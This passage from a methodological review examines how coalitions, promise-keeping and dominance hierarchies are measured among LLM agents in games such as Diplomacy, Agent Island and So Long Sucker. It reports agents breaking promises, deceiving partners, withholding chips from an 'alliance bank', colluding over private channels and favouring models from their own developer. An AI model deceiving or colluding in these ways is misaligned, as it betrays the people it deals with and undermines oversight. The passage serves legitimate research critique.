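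In the majority game, the second player to join adds the 300. Each player is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 100. If A is indispensable, A gets 200 and the others get 50 each. That division reflects their contributions, but it wouldn't last, because A and B together get 250 and could take 300 without C. The survey *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025) likewise lists the Shapley value as a measure of fairness and the core as a measure of stability.

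*Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses the Shapley value to divide credit among LLM agents. The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as agents are added, because it requires the earnings of every possible group. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026), which divides up the electricity used by a batch of requests, reports that the calculation takes 255 separate runs for eight requests and about 4.3 billion for 32. If agents' behaviour varies from run to run, each group would need several runs. The Shapley value also assumes that all the agents form one group, since the shares always add up to what everyone earns together, but whether they do is what a study of coalitions is meant to find out.

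### Three kinds of stability

Agents often can't bargain over shares and can only choose whom to work with. In *Hedonic Coalitions*, Greenberg and Dreze (1980) studied people who care about both which group they belong to and what they consume. In what theorists now call a hedonic game, each player cares only about which group it is in, and ranks the possible groups accordingly. The outcome is a partition, in which every player belongs to exactly one group, possibly a group of one.

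Since *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* by Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), theorists have distinguished several ways a partition of players into groups can be stable. It is Nash-stable if no player would rather move to another existing group or go off alone, whether or not the other group wants the newcomer. It is individually stable if no player can make such a move without leaving a member of the receiving group worse off. It is core-stable if no set of players would all prefer to leave and form their own group.

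The majority game shows how much these can differ. Suppose the members of a winning group must split the 300 equally, so the players choose only their partners.

| Grouping | Nash-stable | Individually stable | Core-stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together (100 each) | Yes | Yes | No |
| A pair and an outsider (150, 150 and 0) | No | Yes | Yes |
| All apart (0 each) | No | No | No |

When all three are together, nobody gains by leaving alone, but any two would gain 50 each by leaving as a pair. When two are together, the outsider would like to join them, so the arrangement is not Nash stable. It is core stable, however, because the pair would lose by admitting the outsider, and neither member can do better with the outsider than with its present partner. Since splits are equal, the outsider can't bid for a partner by offering a larger share. Core stability would therefore predict the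 pairs that Funaki and colleagues saw so often.

The appropriate stability test depends on the environment. If agents can enter any group uninvited, the test is Nash stability. If members can refuse a newcomer, the test is individual stability. If agents can plan a joint exit in private, researchers also need to check core stability. A report that agents formed "stable coalitions" is hard to interpret unless it says which definition it used.

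### Did the agents form stable coalitions?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, applied this theory to language models. They used six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024 that newer ones have long since superseded. Each agent had a score between 0 and 1 in mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group's value is the average of its best score in each skill, minus a cost of coordination that grows faster than the group does:

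$$v(S) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \max_{i \in S} c_{ik} - 0.15\,|S|^{1.3}$$

In this formula, $c_{ik}$ is agent $i$'s score in skill $k$, and $|S|$ is the number of members. Each member gets an equal share, $v(S)/|S|$.

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, an episode was one attempt to form groups for answering one question. In each round, the agents saw the current grouping and considered whether to stay or move, and one agent moved. The episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds, in which case it counted as unstable. The researchers ran 400 episodes under each of six conditions. When the agents only stated a preference, 41.8% of episodes ended in a Nash-stable grouping. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and the researchers' own prompt, "Coalition-of-Thought", raised it to 73.2%. That prompt has the agent consider each member's strengths, the missing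 skills, each group's expected performance and the overhead of coordination.

Agents can have a high stability rate without forming any coalitions. Guo and colleagues illustrate their formula with three agents, whose skills are (0.68, 0.30, 0.40), (0.40, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.76). They give the values of one pair and the trio, and note that the trio is worse. Calculating the values of the remaining groups changes how the example should be interpreted.

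| Group | Average of best scores | Cost | Value | Share per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2 alone | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 alone | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

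Every agent does at least twice as well alone as in any group. Staying apart is the only grouping that is stable in all three senses, so agents that never cooperated would get a perfect score.

The same holds for the six agents in the experiment. The formula gives each agent a value between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, members of any pair at most 0.19 each, and groups of four or more a negative value. The main reason is that a group's skill score can't exceed 1 however many members it has, and the formula divides that score among them. Even without the penalty for coordination, the best pair would have a value of 0.75, or about 0.38 each, while the weakest agent alone would have a value of 0.66.

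Agents in the experiment could work alone, but they formed groups. On average, six agents ended up in 2.8 groups of 2.1 members. In one episode that counted as stable, a GPT-4 agent began alone, which scores 0.57 under the study's formula. It joined two others because it expected their combined skills to raise its coverage of the question from 0.72 to 0.83, but its share of that group would be about 0.04. The coalitions were therefore not stable by the study's own formula.

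Guo and colleagues seem to have judged stability by asking the agents. At the end of an episode, they asked each agent three times whether it would rather be in each of the other groups, or alone, and took the majority answer. The printed prompt lists each group's skills and asks the agent to assess the "communication overhead", but leaves out the cost formula. If so, 73.2% is the proportion of episodes in which the agents said they were content where they were.

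Two of the comparison conditions support this reading. There are 203 ways to divide six agents into groups, and by the formula only one is stable, so random grouping should succeed about 0.5% of the time if all are equally likely, but it scored 28.3%. In another condition, each agent joined whichever group gave it the highest payoff. By the formula, every agent should have immediately chosen to be alone, for a score of 100%, but the reported score is 52.1%. However, raising the cost parameter from 0.10 to 0.20 reduced the average group from 2.4 members to 1.8, which doesn't fit this reading, so the cost must have entered somewhere that the printed prompt does not show.

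Guo and colleagues conclude that stability depends mainly on consistency, meaning how reliably an agent gives the same answer when asked again. Consistency was 0.64, 0.74 and 0.86 under the three prompts, and it predicted the stability rate almost perfectly across five conditions. But their procedure makes this likely, because an episode stops when the agents choose not to move, and the researchers then ask them again, so agents that repeat their answers pass. Guo and colleagues accept that an agent that consistently prefers worse groups still adds to stability. The better prompt also brought the agents' preferences closer to the formula (the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.71), but this improvement tracked the gain in consistency too closely to separate the two with five data points.

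The agents may have been right and the formula wrong. Groups answered their question by majority vote, and accuracy was 0.81 with Coalition-of-Thought, 0.72 with the plain question and 0.58 with random groups. If working together produces more correct answers, the agents had a good reason to join up. Settling this would require a condition that kept all the agents apart, which none of the six did.

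The stability rate also fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. Larger populations usually have more possible moves, and a grouping is unstable if even one agent prefers to move. A fair comparison between populations of different sizes would need a random baseline for each size, along with the number and size of the groups.

### Finding coalitions without a payoff table

In a simulated village or a long political game, researchers cannot specify what each group would earn, so they look for signs of coalitions in the record of what agents did and wrote. Each kind of sign can also appear without a coalition, so each needs its own null model.

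The simplest way to measure coalition formation is to count how often agents vote the same way. Some agreement is due to chance: if two agents each vote yes on 90% of proposals and pay no attention to each other, they will still agree 82% of the time. As a null model, researchers can reshuffle the votes thousands of times, keeping the number of yes votes that each agent cast and each proposal received, and count how often two agents agree at least as much as the real pair did. This accounts for chance but not for shared interests. Two farmers downstream of a planned dam will both vote against it even if they have never met. To detect coordination, an experimenter can run the same agents with the same goals but no messages, and see whether they agree less. Votes can also fail to reveal a coalition, because one with more votes than it needs can let its members vote differently.

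The usual sign of an alliance is that two agents support each other in fights or disputes. But Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez's simulated animals produced this pattern just by standing near the same few others, so the null model must reshuffle helpers only among those close enough to help at the time. An ally may also help by staying out of a fight, which a count of interventions doesn't include.

Gifts and other transfers also mislead over long runs. Suppose six agents each give a coin to a randomly chosen other agent in each of ten rounds. By the end, about 12 of the 15 possible pairs will have exchanged coins in both directions, and a researcher who counted every such pair as friends would find friendships throughout the group, even though the agents act at random. The comparison should keep the amounts each agent gives and receives but shuffle who gives to whom. Even then, ordinary trade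 produces flows in both directions. An agent that gives some partners better terms than others for the same goods is better evidence of a coalition.

Researchers can also combine these contacts into a network and have a program search for communities, sets of agents with more links among themselves than to outsiders. These programs usually find communities even in a random network, because they search through many divisions for the best one. The best division of the real network therefore has to score higher than the best divisions of shuffled networks in which each agent keeps the same number of links. If agents can talk only to others in the same room, the shuffling also has to link only agents who shared a room, or the program will find communities that just reflect who was in which room. Most of these programs also put each agent in exactly one community, so they can't represent an agent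 that has made deals with both sides.

### What agents promise and what they do

Private messages seem to offer the most direct evidence of coalitions, since agents may state their agreements in them. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, tried to extract such agreements from games of Diplomacy between people. In this board game, seven players negotiate in private pairs and then all move at once, and they can break their agreements. The researchers treat each agreement as a separate link between two players, so one player can have agreements with several others.

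One method for detecting agreements between players in the game Diplomacy first uses GPT-4o to pick out the places that two players discussed. A second model, taken from Meta's program CICERO, then predicts each unit's move with and without the conversation. A large shift suggests that the players have agreed on something. In five games that the researchers labelled by hand, only 444 of 16,962 cases contained an agreement, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 97% of the time. On a held-out part of these games, the combined method found 48% of the real agreements, and 63% of the agreements it reported were real. GPT-4o alone found about as many, but only 26% of its reports were correct.

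In the rest of the 140 games, the method found 11,008 agreements, of which players kept 8,344 (76%). A coalition map drawn from the messages alone would have included the roughly one quarter of agreements that players broke. The share kept doesn't quite measure loyalty, because a player may promise a move that it meant to make anyway. CICERO's prediction without the conversation could serve as a null model by estimating how many of the promised moves would have happened regardless.

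Kulkarni and colleagues also tried to predict which promises players would keep, using the value of the agreement to each side and the chance that the other would honour it. Their score ranked the agreed moves first among the alternatives for the same units in 74% of the agreements that players kept and 26% of those they broke. A score based only on the strategic value of the position barely distinguished kept agreements from broken ones. These figures are based on agreements that the program detected, so they are subject to its detection errors.

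Measuring messages and measuring actions can also give different results for language models. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of agents cooperative tasks, such as dividing up software jobs, and opened a private channel between two randomly chosen members without telling them to collude. It tested 19 models on the same problems with and without the channel. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the private channel raised the score by 0.51 on average, with a margin of error from 0.35 to 0.71.

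To measure the actions, Nakamura and colleagues calculated how much more each agent could have gained by choosing differently, and compared the pair with the rest of the team. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the uncertainty range was −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. The advantage increased for 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance. Someone who read only the messages would have reported coalitions, even though these had no reliable effect on the work.

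The judge is another source of error. Its ranking of 36 transcripts agreed fairly well with that of three people on whether collusion had occurred (a Kendall's tau of 0.67), but less well on whether agents planned to tamper with others' decisions (0.37) or to manipulate them (0.42). A private channel also gives agents both secrecy and more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two. A second control group with an extra public channel would help separate them.

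Silent coordination is harder still to measure, since there are no messages to read. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) looks for coalitions in the internal activity of the agents' neural networks. For language models, however, the test uses prompts that describe different patterns of social interaction, so even a clear result would show only that a model can represent a coalition it has read about, not that the test can detect one that two agents have formed.

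*Learning Coalition Structures with Games* (2023) takes the alternative approach of designing a game in which allies and strangers would act differently. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gains by betraying the other, but their combined earnings are highest if neither does. Selfish strangers should therefore betray each other, while members of a coalition, who care about the total, should not. In *Deviate or Not*, Xu, Feng and Fang (2024) address the same problem by recommending a strategy to every agent in each round and observing whether each one would rather do something else. If they can choose the games freely, the number of rounds they need to identify every coalition grows with the logarithm of the number of agents, so doubling the population adds only a few rounds.

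This method can also distinguish allies from agents who merely want the same thing, because the experimenter chooses the payoffs and can set the agents' interests against each other. But it assumes that strangers act selfishly. A language model that cooperates with every agent would seem to be in a coalition with all of them, so an experimenter would first have to observe how the same models play these games with agents they have never met.

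## Do AI agents form alliances and keep them?

Language-model agents readily make deals in games that reward them, and they have kept between about half and three quarters of the promises that researchers tracked. In most of these games, though, a player that nobody helps will probably lose. The results therefore show that agents ally when they benefit from it, but show much less about whether they tend to ally when they have nothing to gain.

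### Alliances before language models

Learning programs don't always form an alliance, even when it would earn them more. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In the paper's game Matching, three players each choose one of two actions. If all three choose the same one, they share a prize of 1 equally. Otherwise, the two who match get a half each and the third gets nothing. If one player always chooses the first action, the other two do best by both choosing the second, which raises their shares from a third to a half. But if only one of them switches to the second action, it gets nothing.

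Hughes and colleagues define an alliance dilemma as a situation in which two players would gain by working together, but greed or fear gives each a reason not to. They found such dilemmas in 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games. In a game called Matching, the learning agents ended up copying a stubborn player unless they cooperated perfectly from the start. They overcame this when they could offer each other contracts that the game enforced.

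Learning agents did better at dividing rewards. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained agents to form teams and share what the team earned. The agents beat hand-written programs and earned close to their Shapley values, meaning each received roughly what it contributed.

In 2022, Meta's CICERO reached human level at Diplomacy, a game in which nothing enforces agreements. Players benefit from alliances because all units are equally strong, so winning a fight often takes support from another player's units. But only one player can reach the 18 territories needed to win outright. CICERO combined a language model with a planning program. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) attributed its success mainly to strategy rather than communication. CICERO's sister program, Diplodocus, played a version of the game without messages, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes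 how it used moves with no tactical purpose to signal cooperation.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that human players who discussed moves, built rapport or apologised more often also gained more territory. The correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24) and may arise partly because players with more allies have more to write about.

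### Broken promises in Diplomacy

CICERO needed special training, but general-purpose models can now play Diplomacy from a written description of the board. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked the promises of four 2025 models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another compared them with the orders that followed. The share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The rates varied more by type of promise than by model.

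| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To attack jointly | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that a player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a correct order. The judge counted failures to act as broken promises, and general-purpose models often got support orders wrong, so some of these "betrayals" were probably mistakes.

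The overall rates of broken promises also depend on what each model promised. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were to attack jointly, compared with 5% of Mistral Small's. If Mistral Small had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2 and broken each type as often as it actually did, it would have broken about 55% of them, more than Kimi-K2 did. The judge may also be unreliable, because Duffy and colleagues checked it only against GPT-4o at other randomness settings, where the verdicts matched 84% of the time on 50 messages.

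People kept 76% of the agreements that Kulkarni and colleagues detected in human games. This is a higher rate than any of these models achieved, but the comparison is rough because the two studies identified agreements differently.

There is some evidence that AI agents can stay friendly with others after it stops benefiting them. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other powers even as it grew. When the models couldn't exchange messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on a score combining survival, territory and speed of winning. With messages, its lead was only 0.65. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the lead shrank because o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends. Messages may also have helped Kimi-K2 more, or the difference may have been luck, since each model played only 20 matches with messages.

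Most models came to regard the other powers as enemies as they gained territory. Claude Opus 4 was the exception. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a public tournament from June 2025, similarly reported that Claude models often chose peace over victory.

### Keeping promises while deceiving partners

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler conquest game to put more weight on negotiation. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. Players can negotiate in private and send troops to help an opponent, but no deal is binding and the first to reach its goal wins. The agents ran on six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Alliances helped them win. An agent won 22.2% of its games when it could negotiate and 12.3% when the researchers barred it from negotiating.

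In this game an agreement could be a promise of troops, a non-aggression pact or an exchange of information. Agents kept 70.2% of their agreements, and people playing from the same starting positions kept 65.4%. O'Neill and colleagues describe the people as significantly less reliable, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7%, was clearly more reliable than the people.

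Gemini 3.1 Pro's private reasoning showed that it also deceived its partners more often, sending a deceptive message in 31.2% of negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the agents overall. An agent can mislead a partner about its goals and still do what it promised. When the researchers told agents to deceive where necessary, the rate of deception rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, but the share of agreements kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. Many of these promises were probably easy to keep. The agents told to deceive won 32.7% of their games, so the rules rewarded deception as well as alliances, at least against opponents that had not been told to deceive.

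The agents also attacked their negotiating partners less than people did. They may have stayed loyal for too long, since people won almost twice as often (41.5% against 22.0%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched people's win rate, attacked its partners about as readily as people did. But people and Gemini 3.1 Pro also negotiated with more of their three opponents, so they had fewer non-partners to attack.

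### Agent Island

*Agent Island* (Murphy, May 2026) describes a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*, played by seven AI players with anonymous code names. In each of five rounds, every player chooses another for a private conversation and then gives a speech to the whole group. The players then vote in secret, and the one with the most votes is eliminated. When two remain, the five eliminated players choose the winner. A player therefore needs allies to survive, but to win it also needs votes from players it may have helped to eliminate.

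Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. Because each game has seven players and one winner, he rated them with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two players. Each model has a strength $\lambda$, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength in the game:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Suppose A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1. Their chances of winning are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The model can also give the probability of any full order of finish by removing the winner and repeating the calculation. If A comes first, B beats C with probability 2/3, so the order A, B, C has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Murphy used only the winner of each game.

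GPT-5.5 came first with a strength of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex with 2.86. In a contest among only these three, their chances of winning under the formula would be 48.6%, 26.7% and 24.7%. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games (45%), while a player chosen at random would win one in seven on average.

The formula assumes that GPT-5.5 is 1.8 times as likely to win as GPT-5.2 no matter who else is playing. Alliances could make this false. If two models reliably protected each other, each would do better when the other was in the game, and a single strength value for each model couldn't represent that.

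Alliances in the game logs are usually pacts between two players not to vote against each other. In a sample game that Murphy prints, players ZJLW and XTFR made such a pact in the first round and agreed to vote together against whoever gave the weakest speech. By the third round XTFR also had a pact with PXBB, and QSZX believed that it had one with PXBB too. ZJLW, XTFR and PXBB all voted that round against QSZX, who had accused XTFR and PXBB of coordinating because they used nearly identical phrases.

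After QSZX's one remaining ally went out in the fourth round, only XTFR, ZJLW and PXBB were left. Players can't vote for themselves, so any player who had pacts with both of the others had to break one. XTFR voted against ZJLW, its ally from the first round, and told the jury that this showed it put principles before loyalty, but PXBB won.

The rules made such a betrayal likely whatever the players' inclinations. It is also hard to tell when a player broke a promise, because XTFR's pacts excluded partners who became evasive or inconsistent, and a player could accuse almost anyone of that. Murphy has published the logs but no count of how many pacts players kept, so we can't yet compare Agent Island's rate with those of the other games.

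### Do models favour their own developer?

Murphy tested whether jurors favoured finalists from their own developer, using games whose two finalists came from different developers. Jurors voted for a finalist from their own developer 8.3 percentage points more often than other jurors voted for that finalist, with a margin of error from 4.7 to 11.8. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI's finalists, 10.4 for Google's, 7.5 for xAI's and 3.7 for Anthropic's, but only the OpenAI result was clearly distinguishable from chance.

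The jurors were already out of the game and had nothing to gain from their votes, so this favouritism is better evidence of a tendency than the pacts are. But it may not be loyalty, since the players were anonymous and models from one developer may write in similar ways or favour the same qualities in a speech. A researcher could test this by having another model rewrite every speech in a common style and checking whether the preference remains. Murphy leaves open whether models from the same developer also protect each other earlier in the game, when their own survival is at stake.

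A more extreme case is a model playing against copies of itself. *So Long Sucker*, a January 2026 post, describes tests of AI models on the 1950 board game of the same name, designed by John Nash and three colleagues, in which a player must eventually betray its allies to win. Against three other models, Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly offered to hold their playing chips in an "alliance bank" for safekeeping, then didn't return them. In 16 games among four copies of Gemini, no player mentioned the bank, and the players mentioned a system of fair turn-taking 377 times.

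The post concludes that Gemini exploits weaker models and cooperates with its equals. It cites games between four copies of Gemini, in which each copy won about 25% of the time, but four copies of one model must average 25% whether they cooperate or not. A reader commenting on *So Long Sucker* points out that stronger opponents may also change which strategies pay off, so less deception doesn't necessarily show that Gemini is more inclined to cooperate. The figures are also uncertain. The post reports that Gemini won 90% of the longest games, but the maker's results page, *SLS-Bench v1*, reports 70%, based on only ten such games. The same page gives Gemini a win rate of 3.7% against people.

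### Changing what the agents are told to want

An experimenter can separate payoff from inclination more directly by keeping the environment fixed and changing the goal. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues did this in *The Energy Society* (July 2026) with five small models, the largest of which had about nine billion parameters. Each agent uses energy for every word it generates, and bigger models use more. Agents gain energy by answering exam questions, and an agent that runs out shuts down until another donates some. The researchers ran the society five times with agents aiming to maximise their own energy and five times with agents aiming to maximise everyone's.

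The study had no formal alliances or promises, so donations are the sign of cooperation. In the basic version, agents with the selfish goal never donated, even though the two largest models shut down in every run. With the shared goal, the most generous agent, which ran on Gemma4-E4B, spent 29% of its actions on donations. When Hansen and colleagues stopped making bigger models use more energy, no agent shut down and none donated under either goal. The agents donated mainly to rescue others, and almost only when their instructions made the others' energy part of the goal. The exceptions were a few donations under the selfish goal when the researchers removed discussion or memory, about 1% of one agent's actions in each case.

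The rescues seem to have been counterproductive. Almost all the donations went to the two largest models, which used more energy than they earned and soon shut down again. Some of the donors shut down as well. Three of the five agents earned more than they spent when given the selfish goal, but none did when given the shared one. The society trying to maximise its total energy therefore almost certainly ended up with less energy than the selfish one.

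Sabotage was rare. In one variant, an agent could spend 10 energy to make a job worthless to everyone, and only one agent did, four times in all. But an agent that wants energy for itself gains nothing directly by spending 10 to deprive others, so the rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of goodwill.

Discussing their plans seemed to help even selfish agents avoid choosing the same question, which matters because agents that successfully answer the same question split the reward. Agents with the selfish goal chose the same question as another agent 12.8 times per run when they could discuss their plans, and 21.0 times when they couldn't. Part of the increase came from more agents surviving without the cost of discussion, so there were more agents to choose the same question. In the variant where every agent survived, they made the same choice as another agent 19.2 times per run even with discussion.

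### Cooperation that does not pay

*Cooperate to Compete* offers some evidence of the best kind that agents are inclined to cooperate, because by default they cooperated more than was good for them. They reached a deal in 94% of their negotiations, and promised an opponent troops about six times as often per deal as people did. When the researchers told an agent to press for better terms, it still closed 95% of its negotiations, and its win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%. O'Neill and colleagues note that models trained to be helpful assistants may have trouble acting as competitors.

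However, readily agreeing to proposals is different from seeking out partners and standing by them. The agents' instructions also suggested using conversations to form alliances, and the rules of Agent Island require every player to choose a partner to talk to in private. In experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, where nobody suggested an alliance, a private channel made agents' messages look more collusive but had no reliable effect on their actions.

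A direct test would keep one of these games but remove the reward for allying. In Agent Island, for example, a lottery could decide who leaves each round and who wins, while the players still talked and cast votes they knew would not count. If agents still made pacts and voted accordingly, that would be evidence of a tendency to ally, or at least of a habit learned from human stories about similar games.

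## How can a hierarchy be measured?

A group of agents can have a hierarchy with or without alliances. "Hierarchy" has several meanings. One is the pecking order, which biologists have measured in hens and other animals for a century, and their methods also work on records of AI agents' behavior. These methods need care in small groups, where chance alone often produces a perfect pecking order, and many games used to test AI agents have fewer than eight players.

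### Five things called a hierarchy

| Kind of hierarchy | Who ranks higher | Evidence in a record of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Whoever the other yields to in a conflict | Disputes between pairs, and who backed down |
| Status | Whoever the others respect and think competent | Who defers to whom without a threat |
| Formal authority | Whoever the rules entitle to give orders | The rules themselves |
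| Network position | Whoever more messages or influence pass through | Who talks to whom, and who acts on it |
| Wealth or attention | Whoever has more | Coins held, replies received |

These rankings can disagree. *Layered Social Network Analysis Reveals Complex Relationships in Kindergarteners* compares who was aggressive towards whom with who followed whom. The two networks matched more closely when leaders were lined up with submissive children than with aggressive ones. A researcher who ranked the class by aggression would therefore probably misidentify its leaders.

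Unequal wealth can also arise without anyone yielding. Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, describe how hermit crabs move between empty snail shells. One crab takes a vacant shell, a second crab takes the one it left, and so on. Some crabs end up with better shells than others, but no step in the chain requires a fight.

Formal authority is different because the experimenter usually writes it into the rules. *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) describes simulated animals that could command one another under five sets of rules. Under one set, any animal could command any other. Under others, an animal could command only younger animals, or only those with lower scores. Finding such a hierarchy in the record is not a discovery, but testing whether it improves the group's results may be informative. Even formal authority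 need not rank everyone. When a commander had to be both older and higher-scoring, an old animal with a low score and a young one with a high score had no authority over each other.

### From wins and losses to a ranking

To measure dominance, a researcher records who won each dispute and enters the totals in a win-loss matrix. Suppose six agents, A to F, compete for resources and each pair has ten disputes. Each row of the matrix shows how many disputes one agent won against each of the others.

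| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Others dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 2 | – | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | – | 6 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 4 | – | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | – | 7 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 0 |

The researcher has to decide what counts as a win. For animals, Smit (2024) recommends using only conflicts with a clear outcome, and preferably ritualised signs of yielding. Among AI agents, the nearest equivalent is probably an explicit concession, such as withdrawing a claim.

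An agent dominates another if it wins most of their disputes. Landau (1951), in *On Dominance Relations and the Structure of Animal Societies*, reduced the last column of such a table to a single number. If $n$ is the size of the group and $v_j$ is how many others member $j$ dominates, then

$$h = \frac{12}{n^3-n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(v_j-\frac{n-1}{2}\right)^2$$

Members dominate $(n-1)/2$ others on average, and $h$ measures how widely their scores spread around that average. It is 1 for a perfect pecking order, in which the top member dominates everyone, the next dominates everyone but the top member, and so on. It is 0 if all members dominate the same number of others. In the example, the average is 2.5 and the squared differences from it add up to 15.5. Multiplying by 12/210 gives $h$ = 0.89.

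The agents fall short of 1 because C dominates D, D dominates E, and E dominates C, a rock-paper-scissors loop called a cyclic triad. When every pair has a winner, $h$ is really a count of such loops. If there are $d$ of them,

$$h = 1-\frac{24\,d}{n^3-n}$$

so in a group of six each loop lowers $h$ by about 0.11.

In many groups, some pairs never meet. De Vries (1995) showed in *An improved test of linearity in dominance hierarchies* that the usual practice of treating these pairs as ties makes the linearity index too low. His corrected version, $h'$, is now standard for incomplete records. A missing conflict can also be evidence of rank, because an animal that avoids another may have submitted to it long before observation began.

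Adding up a whole record can also hide brief changes, such as cycles. About half of the 14 groups of four hens that Chase and Lindquist discuss had a cycle at some point in 12 hours of observation. The cycles ended after an average of 5.2 attacks, while triads without a cycle kept their order for an average of 54.3.

### How decisive the wins are

Landau's $h$ ignores the margin of victory. If the higher-ranking agent in every pair wins 60% of their disputes, $h$ will be 1 after enough disputes, just as if it had won them all. To capture the difference, de Vries, Stevens and Vervaecke (2006), in *Measuring and testing the steepness of dominance hierarchies*, proposed a second measure. It starts from David's score, which for each member is

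$$DS = w + w_2 - l - l_2$$

Here $w$ is the sum of the proportions of disputes the member won against each opponent, and $l$ is the same sum for losses. $w_2$ weights each proportion of wins by that opponent's $w$, so beating a strong opponent raises the score more. $l_2$ weights each proportion of losses by that opponent's $l$, so losing to a weak opponent lowers the score more.

De Vries and colleagues rescale the scores to run from 0 to $n-1$ and fit a straight line to them in order of rank. The steepness is how far the line falls per rank. It is 1 if the higher-ranking member of every pair always wins, and 0.2 in the group where the higher-ranking member wins 60% of the time.

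If every pair has met, the rescaled score is just $w$. In the six-agent example, the scores run from 4.6 for A to 0.6 for F, and the steepness is 0.73. The weighting by opponents matters only when some pairs have not met. Among seven bonobos that de Vries and colleagues use as an illustration, two had almost the same $w$, 3.99 and 3.94. One had met only four opponents and almost never lost, while the other had met all six. Their David's scores were 11.64 and 6.61.

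A short record makes a hierarchy look too steep, because an agent that has won its only dispute with another has a perfect record against it. De Vries and colleagues therefore replace the win rate $s/m$, for $s$ wins in $m$ disputes, with $(s+0.5)/(m+1)$. One win out of one then counts as 0.75, and five out of five as 0.92. The correction lowers the steepness of the six-agent example from 0.73 to 0.66.

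A group can have a clear order that is hardly steep. De Vries and colleagues constructed a group of seven with an $h'$ of 0.95, which chance would rarely produce. Its steepness was only 0.36, and random results would be at least that steep 17% of the time. Ranks in that group predict the winner of most pairings but not how often that winner wins. More recently, *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups* bases steepness on Elo ratings, estimated in a way that accounts for uncertainty in the results.

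### What chance produces in a small group

Suppose the agents are all alike and a coin toss decides which member of each pair dominates. A group of $n$ has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so there are $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ equally likely outcomes. Of these, $n!$ are perfect pecking orders, one for each way of ranking the members, so the probability of a perfect order is

$$P = \frac{n!}{2^{\,n(n-1)/2}}$$

Landau showed that the expected value of $h$ under the same assumption is $3/(n+1)$.

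| Agents | Chance of a perfect order | Expected $h$ | Largest possible Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 11.7% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 2.2% | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.27 | 0.90 |

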